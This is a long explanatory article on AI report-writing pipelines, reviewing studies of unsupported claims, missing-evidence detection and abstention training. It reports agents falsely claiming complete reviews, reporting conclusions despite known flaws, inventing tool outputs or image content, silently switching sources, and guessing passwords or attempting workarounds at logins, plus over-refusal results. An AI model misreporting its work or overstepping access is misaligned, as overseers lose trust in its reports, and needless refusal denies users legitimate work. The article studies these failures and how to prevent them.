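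| Hurricane Maria | 8.9% | 12.5% | 85.8% |

The last column shows that the models mostly repeated numbers from the posts rather than inventing them. They left out most official figures because the posts didn't contain them. Kumar manually checked 50 official figures that the software had failed to find in the posts, and 45 were missing. Because of this gap in the posts, the low match rates don't measure how often the models invented numbers.

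A reader of the drafts would have trouble seeing that gap. One of the prompts listed the 15 types of information and asked the models to use them as headings, so a draft could look organized regardless of the evidence behind it. Kumar also lowered the score for any heading with little or nothing under it, but the best result on Idai fell only from 0.827 to 0.824, because the sections did contain text even though most of the official numbers were missing.

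Kumar then asked a model to rate each draft from 1 to 10 for usefulness, clarity, organization and credibility, without giving it the list. These general ratings correlated weakly with completeness on Idai (0.25) and negatively on the two hurricanes. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Asking a model "Is this a good report?" in a pipeline would therefore reveal little about what is missing.

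The study has limits. Only Kumar checked the judges' work by hand, on 100 items from one disaster, and both drafting models came from the same company. Completeness also isn't the same as support, so the results don't directly show whether quality ratings detect unsupported claims. But the practical advice to check a draft's figures, dates and sources rather than its headings is sound.

### Reviewers that certified a flawed proof

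Giving a reviewer the evidence helps only if the reviewer reads it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The researchers planted defects in the files and used the agents' logs to check which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

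By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest.

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
| --- | --- |
| Read at least part of every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
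| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that more checking was needed. An editor who relies on a reviewer's statement that "all claims were checked" may be trusting a false claim like those in the third row. A log of what the reviewer opened is better evidence of checking.

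In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate work to other agents raised the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. A larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading about being incomplete (93.8%, up from 80.7%), but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reviews fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews.

Even when all the evidence for a defect had appeared in an agent's context, the agent failed to report the defect about 17% of the time. To see how this happens, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked for a sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, replacing the condition in the file with the stronger one that the standard argument requires. The model reported no defect because its corrected version was valid.

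The same approvals stated that every step in the proof had a justification, but one step, the faulty one, had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model was recognizing a familiar argument instead of checking the proof it was given. They present this as an interpretation and don't say how often it happened. The other results also come from scenarios they designed to require thorough reading, so the rates may be lower for simpler reviews.

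A reviewer of the library report could make the same mistake. Note 2 gives the opening hours, but a reviewer who expects evidence of impact might remember it as "longer hours improved access", which would support the sentence.

People may have the same weakness, though the evidence is indirect. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which human raters judged answers to be more factual when the tone was assertive, even though the answers were not. They also cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without an equal gain in correctness. In the small audit test described earlier, the people without the saved records reported only one finding that matched a planted error. None of this measures how often an editor misses a generic unsupported sentence. A direct test would plant such sentences in finished reports and randomly assign editors to work with or without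 the notes.

### Finding a flaw and reporting the conclusion anyway

A reviewer can also find a serious problem that then goes uncorrected in the text. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out a whole research project, from initial idea to written report and final review of their own work. They ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks and sorted the failures into 45 patterns.

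In the most common pattern, found in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw during its own review, then reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent recognized that the baseline for its comparison was broken and could have fixed it with one line of code. Instead, it opened the abstract with the claim that depended on the broken baseline. Fei and colleagues point out that a self-review only adds more text unless something in the system forces the report to change.

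The 82.5% figure calls for some caution because an AI judge labelled the runs. Fei and colleagues also place this pattern in a group they treat as less reliable, since it requires judging the agent's reasoning. The judge looked for faults in research projects, so the rate may not apply to an editor checking prose against notes.

Other patterns were closer to evidence-free elaboration. In 72.1% of runs, the report described a method that didn't match the agent's code, and in 60.5% it contained claims that couldn't be traced to anything the agent had run. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight combinations, while invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest combinations. If published reports follow the same pattern, invented references could become less common as models improve, while unsupported claims stay just as frequent.

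Fei and colleagues also tested how much a judge gains from seeing the files behind a report. They compared two judges with human experts on 50 runs. One read only the transcript of the run, in a single call, and found 63.5% of the failures that the experts had identified. The other could open the code, logs and data, and found 80.7%. Its findings were also correct more often (85.4%, compared with 70.2%). Some of the improvement may come from the second judge's instructions, which were also more detailed.

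### A review protocol

Publishers could use these findings to design a two-stage review. The protocol below is a proposal, so they should test it on their own reports before relying on it.

The coherence editor works first and needs only the draft. A support reviewer who didn't write the draft then receives the edited text with all the notes, the saved sources and the search history. This reviewer comes last because earlier edits can add claims. Any sentence changed after this review goes back for another check.

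The support reviewer can be a person or a model. For each sentence, the reviewer must copy the supporting words from the notes before giving a verdict, and a script checks that those words appear in the notes. This makes it harder to approve a sentence based on a remembered or corrected version of the evidence. The script also records which notes and sentences the reviewer opened, so nobody has to rely on the reviewer's account. If a model does the review, a person should check the sentences it fails and a sample of those it passes.

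**Which sentences to check.** Some sentences always need checking:

- headings, and the first and last sentences of each section
- claims about effects, causes, trends or importance
- figures, dates, names and quotations
- anything flagged by the sentence-level procedure in the previous section
- every sentence in a section for which the pipeline found no notes.

The reviewer also checks a random sample of the rest. Suppose 100 sentences remain and the reviewer checks 30 of them. The chance of missing every unsupported sentence depends on how many there are:

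| Unsupported sentences among the 100 | Chance that a sample of 30 contains none of them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 2% |

A sample of this size will usually reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a single bad sentence, so the reviewer should check the most important sentences whether or not they are in the sample. The table's figures also depend on the reviewer recognizing every unsupported sentence in the sample. If any sampled sentence fails, the reviewer should check all the rest.

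An unsupported claim about the main question, such as whether the library trial worked, blocks publication until somebody finds a source, cuts the claim or replaces it with a statement that the evidence is missing. A quotation that code can't find in its source also blocks publication, as does a log showing that the reviewer skipped a required sentence. To prevent the most common failure in Fei and colleagues' study, any flaw the reviewer calls critical stays open until the text changes or a named editor records a reason for leaving it. Padding and clumsy wording don't block publication.

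Checking mainly takes up the reviewer's time, and how much depends heavily on whether the pipeline has kept claims attached to their sources. If 40 of a report's 140 sentences always need checking and a random sample adds 30 more, the reviewer has 70 to check. In the studies described earlier, annotators needed up to 35 seconds a sentence when they had a specific passage to check, and about 10 minutes when they had to search everything an agent had read. At those rates, the 70 sentences would take up to about 41 minutes with specific passages, or nearly 12 hours without them.

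A mixed case is more realistic. If 60 of the sentences have a linked passage and 10 don't, the review takes about two and a quarter hours, or £90 at an assumed £40 an hour. Checking the other 70 sentences after a failure would add about 41 minutes if they all have links. These estimates exclude time spent repairing the text and rely on timings from annotators doing narrower tasks, so a publisher should time a few of its own reviews before setting a budget.

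Short reports don't need sampling. The library report has 20 sentences and six notes, so the reviewer can check every sentence against every note.

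## Recognising and stating that evidence is missing

A reviewer who blocks the library report's impact sentence can ask for a statement that the evidence is missing, but it would take less work if the pipeline wrote that statement in the first place. To do so, the pipeline has to check whether its notes are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough evidence to settle the point in the outline.

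A pipeline can check whether its notes are sufficient to answer a question before drafting, but a checker can test whether a source supports a claim only after the claim has been written. To check sufficiency, the pipeline first has to turn each heading into questions. "Impact" might become "Did more people use the branches after the hours changed?" and "Who came in the evenings?", and the six notes don't contain the answer to either.

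### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context*, a Google study by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a definition that a pipeline can use. A set of passages is sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in them. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

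Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Passages can be sufficient even if they are wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

The researchers then compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the passages did answer some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all makes a model more confident. If so, a drafting model given six good notes about opening hours and budgets could be more likely to write about impact than one given an empty file.

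Models still correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient passages, so the researchers don't recommend declining all of them. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes it had a good chance of guessing, as with a yes-or-no question. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to decline. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

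That design is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but a publisher should be stricter. A model could correctly guess the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Did the trial help residents?" and still have no evidence for it. The guess is useful only as a lead for another search.

The study also covers questions with short answers, and the researchers note that summaries may work differently. They give the example of a request to summarize reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca, where the passages might contain hotel reviews but none of five-star hotels. The library notes pose a similar problem because they contain reactions to the trial but no results.

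### Noticing, declining and saying so

Once the notes are insufficient, a drafting model needs three abilities to handle the gap well, and each can fail while the others work.

| Ability | How it fails in the library report |
| --- | --- |
| Noticing the gap | The model takes the librarian's remark as evidence of impact |
| Deciding not to fill it | The model's reasoning mentions that there are no visitor figures, but the draft still contains the impact sentence |
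| Saying what is missing | The draft drops "Impact" without comment, or says only that "more research is needed" |

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models notice that information is missing and whether they then abstain. The models answered questions that lacked necessary information, and a model judge read their reasoning to see whether they recognized the problem. Without special training, the models tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions. Reinforcement learning on such questions helped two open models, but both still noticed the problem more often than they abstained. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed it in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed it in 64.7% and abstained in 52.7%.

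Gu and colleagues focus on cases where a model notices the gap and answers anyway. Assuming the models abstained only after noticing a gap, Qwen noticed it and still answered on 14.2% of questions, and DeepSeek did so on 12.0%. But Qwen never noticed the gap in 22.2% of cases and DeepSeek in 35.3%, so failing to notice was the more common problem for both.

One remedy is to make the model state whether a question is answerable before it starts solving it. After being rewarded for this in training, models abstained almost every time they had detected a gap. A pipeline can follow the same order without any training. One model call judges whether the notes are sufficient for each question, and ordinary code starts the drafting call only if they are. The drafting model therefore can't fill a gap that the first call detected, but the method still depends on the first call detecting it.

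The study doesn't measure the third ability separately, because it counts a bare "the information is insufficient" as abstaining. If Qwen usefully explained the gap in 80% of the cases where it abstained, it would produce a useful flag for about half of all gaps (63.6% × 80% = 51%).

### Spotting what a document leaves out

Missing evidence may be hard for a model to notice because a gap gives it nothing to read. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a very simple form. It gave models original poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies missing about 10% of the lines, and asked which lines had been removed.

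The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 of 71.2%. On code changes, no model scored above 40%. Finding added lines was much easier, and the three models tested on inserted lines from *Harry Potter* scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models were worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing, which is a concern for a report with one gap among many well-supported sections.

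Marking each gap with a placeholder such as "missing line" raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues think models overlook gaps because the attention mechanism works by relating tokens to each other, and a missing line leaves no token to relate to. The placeholder result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

These models date from early 2025, so the scores may be out of date. The task was also easier than a pipeline's in one respect, because the models had the complete original. The library pipeline has no such original to compare with its notes, and the closest substitute is its list of outline questions. Code can compare that list with the notes and write "no evidence found" beside every unanswered question. Mind2Report's ban on entries such as "not mentioned" removes this kind of marker.

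### Withholding an image, a file or a tool

Developers also test models by asking about something they haven't supplied. The Decoder reports on an experiment by Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues in which GPT-5.1 answered questions about missing images. In one condition, the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, the prompt told the model there was no image and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored as well or better in the first condition, when it described images that weren't there. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would therefore favour this behaviour, even though it misleads users.

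The digest *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on missing files and missing tools, with 500 prompts of each kind. When an attachment was absent or a placeholder unfilled, the model avoided inventing content in 93.8% of cases, which leaves about 31 failures. When the task needed a tool that the model didn't have, it avoided doing so in 84.8% of cases, which leaves about 76. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided it in only 26.0% of the tool prompts, and often made up a command's output as though the command had run.

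The newest system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, also point to improvement:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the task normally requires a search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio alone doesn't show how often Astra fails.
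- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 finds Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs.

The same card gives an example of models trying to get round a gap. When a computer task led to a login screen and nobody had supplied a password, every production Claude model tried to guess the login details in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. It would have been better to report that the password was missing.

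A model that gets better at recognising missing inputs doesn't necessarily get better at recognising gaps in its own knowledge. On factual questions without sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

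Agents have more ways to hide missing evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and files that couldn't be downloaded. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without telling the user. In the library pipeline, an agent could report visitor figures from another city's trial without saying that it had switched sources.

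Models may not report missing evidence even when given the option. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice clinical questions and included "insufficient information" as an option. Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. A model could likewise leave an optional "not found" field in a drafting form blank, which is another reason to have code fill it in.

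Most of these tests withhold something whose absence is obvious, such as a file that the prompt mentions. If nobody ever collected visitor figures, nothing in the prompt points to their absence, so a pipeline will probably miss more gaps than these results suggest. A more realistic test would follow the design of *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which pairs each solvable language puzzle with a copy that lacks one necessary example. A publisher could delete the visitor figures from a report's notes and see whether the new draft flags the gap. Running the pipeline on the complete notes as well would show whether it flags gaps that don't exist.

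### Seventy gaps in a tender

When a pipeline detects that evidence is missing, the right response depends on why. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, studied the causes of such gaps in a system that writes tenders, the formal bids companies submit for contracts. For one public-sector tender, they compared the system's answers with a bid that the company's staff had written and submitted before the system existed.

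A model judge rated the system's answers at least as good as the human ones in 40 of 55 sections (73%). In the other 15, it identified 70 specific things the system's answers lacked. A classifier then sorted these gaps by cause into four groups, using a software check of which names in each gap appeared anywhere in the system's sources.

| Cause | Gaps | Share | Library equivalent | Suitable response |
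| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information unavailable | 48 | 69% | The council has visitor counts but never gave them to the pipeline | Search elsewhere, ask somebody or flag the gap |
| Available but unused | 15 | 21% | A note contains visitor counts and the draft ignores it | Redraft using the note |
| No longer policy | 0 | 0% | An old report has a figure that the council has since withdrawn | Leave it out |
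| Not required | 7 | 10% | The notes omit the colour of the reading room | Do nothing |

In nine of the 15 weaker sections, all the missing information was either unavailable or not required. Counting those nine as successes raises the score from 40 to 49 sections out of 55, or from 73% to 89%. Yu, Mathew and Wang treat the two scores as lower and upper bounds. The lower score counts information the system never had against the writing, but the higher score is too generous, because a bid without a subcontractor's business number is deficient whatever the reason. Every gap that matters affects the reader, so 73% is the better guide to the finished document. Developers can use the difference between the scores to judge how much the system might gain from better sources.

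The zero for policy is wrong, because the researchers found one case by hand. The judge had marked the system down for not naming a subcontractor that the company no longer names. The classifier also came from the same model family as the writer and the judge, and all 70 gaps came from one tender, so the exact shares may not apply to other pipelines. The four causes should still be useful in any of them.

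"Unavailable" can also mean either that nobody has the information or that somebody has it but the pipeline doesn't. In the second case, a phone call may be more useful than another search.

Information can also be in the pipeline without reaching the drafting model. Staff had left 228 comments on the tender forms, and the system matched each comment to a question by its exact position. Ninety matched nothing and disappeared without warning, so one binding requirement appeared in none of 253 drafted answers. After the developers had a model match comments by meaning instead, 97.8% of the comments reached a question and the requirement appeared in 24 answers. The drafting model's input is the same whether a comment was lost or never written, so diagnosing a gap requires the search history and the original sources as well as the notes.

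### Choosing between four responses

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search again | The evidence probably exists and the first search was thin | The pipeline accepts a weak source just to close the question |
| Cut the section | Readers don't need the point | Readers don't learn that anybody looked |
| Narrow the claim | The notes support a smaller claim that is still useful | Readers take the smaller claim as an answer to the larger question |
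| Tell the reader | The point matters and the evidence is still missing | The flag is too vague to help |

For the library's "Impact" section, the pipeline should first search again, with one query about evening visits and another about loans. If these find nothing, an editor could ask the council. If the evidence is still missing, the best option is to tell the reader so and rename the section "What is known about the results". Cutting the section would be a poor choice because most readers will want to know whether the trial worked. Narrowing the claim to "two branches stayed open later" would make it true, but it would look like a result under the heading "Impact".

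A model that cuts unsupported claims can also cut good evidence. The tender system's final editing step could originally delete material it classed as unsubstantiated. On one bid, it removed between 40% and 75% of the strongest evidence, because measured results with no technical detail beside them looked like empty claims. The step can now only add, reframe, flag or mark text for a person to decide on, and software reports any edit that shortens an answer by more than 15%.

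The system also leaves placeholders for prices instead of inventing them. A placeholder works well in a draft that a person will complete, but a published report needs a sentence that makes sense to readers.

### Good and bad gap flags

Suppose the search history shows that the library pipeline searched three websites on 14 May. A good gap flag would be:

> We could not establish whether the trial increased library use. On 14 May we searched the council, library and local newspaper websites for data on evening visits and loans, and for user surveys, and found none. The council may hold visitor counts that we did not see.

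This identifies the unanswered question, the evidence sought, where and when the pipeline looked, and who might know more. The search history supports every part except the last, which is hedged with "may". A reader could use this information to continue the search.

"More research is needed to understand the full impact of the trial" would be a bad flag, even though it sounds candid. The word "full" implies that part of the impact is already known, and the sentence would fit any trial.

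*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for labelling steps in a model's reasoning, with a rule for recognising statements that information is missing. A sentence qualifies only if it says that something needed is unknown, ambiguous or not provided. General uncertainty, hedging and plans to look for the information don't qualify, and an assumption qualifies only if the sentence also says what is missing. The same rule would work as a first filter for drafts. It would reject "The longer hours may have helped shift workers" and accept "The search found no data on who came".

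The filter would also accept "There is no evidence that the trial increased library use", which is a worse flag than it looks. Three different statements are easy to confuse here:

1. We found no figures for evening visits.
2. No figures for evening visits exist.
3. Evening visits did not increase.

"There is no evidence that the branches were full" could mean that the writer found no evidence, that no evidence exists, or that the branches were not full. An empty search supports only the first. The third could be false even if the second is true, because the branches might have been full every night without anybody counting.

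How far an empty search supports the second statement depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the figures exist, and r the probability that the search would find them if they did. After an empty search,

probability that the figures exist = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

With p at 50%, an unsuccessful search that would find existing figures 90% of the time lowers the probability that they exist to 9%. A search that would find them only 30% of the time lowers it only to 41%. A publisher can estimate this rate, r, by running the same kind of search for similar figures that it knows exist. For the visitor counts, r may be very low, since no web search can find a spreadsheet that the council never put online.

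A flag for missing evidence is most likely to reach the published text if it starts as an entry in the notes, for example "Question: did evening visits rise? Searched: three sites, 14 May. Result: nothing found." Code can carry that entry through every stage, as Munin does with its unresolvable questions, and block publication if any unresolved question has no matching statement in the final text.

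## Training models to flag gaps

The procedures in the previous section add code and separate checks around the drafting model so that the reader is told about gaps. It would be simpler if the model flagged gaps unprompted, and whether it does depends partly on what its training rewarded.

### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

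p − k(1 − p)

points from giving it. This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty, even a wild guess is better than an honest admission. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They propose that tests state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question and set the penalty to match. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

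Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for saying so, a guess still has the higher expected score. The argument is mathematical, however, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guesses less.

The argument also assumes that a grader will mark a bad answer wrong, but graders rarely mark a generic sentence wrong. Suppose a grader with web access would do so for the library's impact sentence only 2% of the time. With k at 3, the sentence has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.06 = 0.92, and a gap flag scores 0. The penalty would have to exceed 49 before the flag scored higher. At that level, stating a start date that the model was 95% sure of would also have a lower expected score than flagging a gap, so raising the penalty would make the model withhold useful facts before it stopped writing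 the generic sentence.

A developer can fix the rule by penalizing claims that the notes don't support, whether or not they are true. If a checker given only the notes accepts the impact sentence 20% of the time, the sentence's expected score with k = 3 is 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, well below the flag's score. The outcome depends on the checker, which may be too lenient with generic text.

### Preferring the text that matches the notes

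He et al., who created PIC-Bench to test whether models add claims to a complete list, also trained a model not to do so. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions, biographies, summaries and long answers, each paired with the claims it contained. They then trained it on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected.

To make a pair, He and colleagues took a list of claims and a text that used them, removed some of the claims at random, and had the fine-tuned model write a new text from the shorter list. Which text is better depends on the list in the prompt. If the library notes had included visitor figures, the pairs might look like this:

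| Claims in the prompt | Preferred text | Rejected text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them, including 4,000 evening visits | Reports the visits | Leaves them out |
| The same list without the visits | Leaves them out | Reports the visits |

The second row is the useful one for preventing elaboration. In that row, a true and fluent sentence about evening visits ranks lower because the prompt no longer supports it.

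Each example contributes only one of the two rows. The training uses the first row if the shortened text seems to have lost too much to fulfil the instruction, and the second row otherwise. To estimate whether the text has lost too much, He and colleagues use the probability that a reference model assigns to the last few words of each text.

The resulting model, PIC-LM, raised the average F1 from 69.1% to 91.0% on tasks that required every claim. Fine-tuning alone had reached 81.9%, and GPT-4o scored 90.5%. On tasks where the model could choose among the claims, precision rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. When given retrieved passages for a set of ambiguous questions, it included 61.5% of the expected answers, up from 52.5%. PIC-LM's rating from an evaluator model for following instructions also rose from 3.75 to 3.92 out of 5, so it wasn't simply listing the claims.

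Completely clean outputs remained uncommon. Only 28.0% had a perfect F1, although that was up from 3.7%. On the tasks that allowed a choice, 52.9% had perfect precision, fewer than the 57.8% after fine-tuning alone. (The 52.9% may be slightly off, since the table gives 49.3% for both of the tasks it averages.)

PIC-LM learned to leave out information missing from the notes. He and colleagues didn't train it to refuse, so it has no rate of wrongly refused answers. It would omit the library's impact sentence without telling readers that the evidence was missing.

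### Paying extra for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for explaining why it can't answer. One of its examples is a question about the value of x² + y that doesn't define y. A good response says "I don't know" and points out that y has no definition.

They began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on a set of 50,000 paired questions, drawing about 30% of the training questions from those with no answer. The algorithm, GRPO, which most of the studies below also use, samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

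| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" and the right missing item | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

The model can't see which column applies. Let u be its estimate of the chance that the question has no answer, and suppose it would get an answerable question right half the time. The expected reward for answering is 0.5(1 − u). The expected reward for abstaining with the right missing item is u − (1 − u), which beats answering once u passes 60%. Without the right item, it is 0.3u − (1 − u), which beats answering only once u passes 83%. The reward therefore encourages a model to abstain at a lower u when it knows what is missing.

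The table compares the trained model, Abstain-R1, with variants and with untrained models on a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Abstains when there is no answer | Also names what is missing | Wrongly abstains | Answers correctly when it can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for wrongly abstaining | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
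| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, five examples in the prompt | 66.2% | 60.1% | 15.0% | 70.8% |

The improvement from 0.6% to 55.1% is large, and wrong refusals rose by only 1.6 points compared with the untrained model. But the model in the fourth row, trained without any unanswerable questions, almost never refused wrongly and got 10 points more of the answerable questions right. Liang, Zhai and Kang say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model but not compared with the one in the fourth row.

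The extra reward for naming the missing item also contributed less than might be expected from the design. The model still named the item in 50.2% of cases without that reward, but in only 8.5% without the initial fine-tuning, so most of the skill came from imitating good examples. A publisher could start by putting such examples in the prompt. Doing so gave the untrained 3B model most of the improvement that training did, and made the 32B model better than Abstain-R1 at naming what was missing.

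### Setting the reward for refusal by difficulty

A fixed reward for refusing is risky because refusing is easier than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained an agent from scratch and added a reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

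Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without refusals gets the question right, and call this p. The starting reward for refusing is

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ,

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Lower values make refusal less attractive. With γ at 0.2, refusing earns about 0.02 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, 0.13 at 50% and 0.45 at 5%. On the hardest questions, the agent therefore gains by answering only if its search brings the chance of being right above 45%.

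A second adjustment corrects over-refusal during training. The success rates set a target refusal rate for each batch of questions. The reward for refusing falls to as low as −1 if the agent refuses more often than the target, and rises to as high as 1 if it refuses less often.

The table shows averages over three sets of questions for agents that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples.

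| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| By difficulty, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| By difficulty, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

With γ at 0.2, the agent refused 18 more questions per hundred than the agent with no reward for refusing. It gave almost 16 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer correct ones, so roughly one in eight of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. The fixed reward reduced wrong answers by about as much but reduced correct answers by six.

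Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had much less predictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, agents trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, while agents that had already learned to search refused 1.8%.

AWA-RL teaches a model to refuse when it would probably be wrong, which is different from refusing when the evidence is missing. A model can often fail on a question because it searches badly, even though the answer is in Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues warn that such an agent might refuse more often on minority cultures and other subjects that models know less well. In a report, "the search found no evidence" would then sometimes mean only that the agent searched badly.

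### Stopping early and rewriting failures

Models often notice a gap and carry on regardless. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which supplied the previous section's rule for recognizing a flag, finds that models need at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what is missing. Its reward, SURE, pays them to stop there:

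reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

In this formula, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains scores 0.625. If it had abstained right after sentence 10, it would have scored 1.

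*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* describes training three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion on arithmetic problems with a missing number and on a mixed set of other questions. Correct abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 for a simple length penalty. The 3-point drop includes both wrong answers and wrongful refusals, so it is unclear how much of it came from over-refusal.

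Other models almost never refuse, so training has few refusals to reward. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, had this problem with puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a model trained this way should refuse whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. After training, Qwen3-8B refused 0.5% of the puzzles and got 37% wrong.

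To create the missing examples, Guan and colleagues take each failed attempt and replace the final answer with an apology and a short summary of how far the model got. They add this version to the training data with a reward of 0 and keep the original with its reward of −1. After training with these rewritten failures, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 26% before any training to 2%, and its correct answers rose slightly from 59.7% to 61.0%.

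The habit carried over in part to Sudoku, which the model had not seen in training. Wrong answers fell from 43% to 17%, and accuracy barely changed, though the larger Qwen3-14B lost about 6 points of accuracy on Sudoku. A comparison model, fine-tuned on a fixed set of correct answers and refusals, did well on the number puzzles but refused 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

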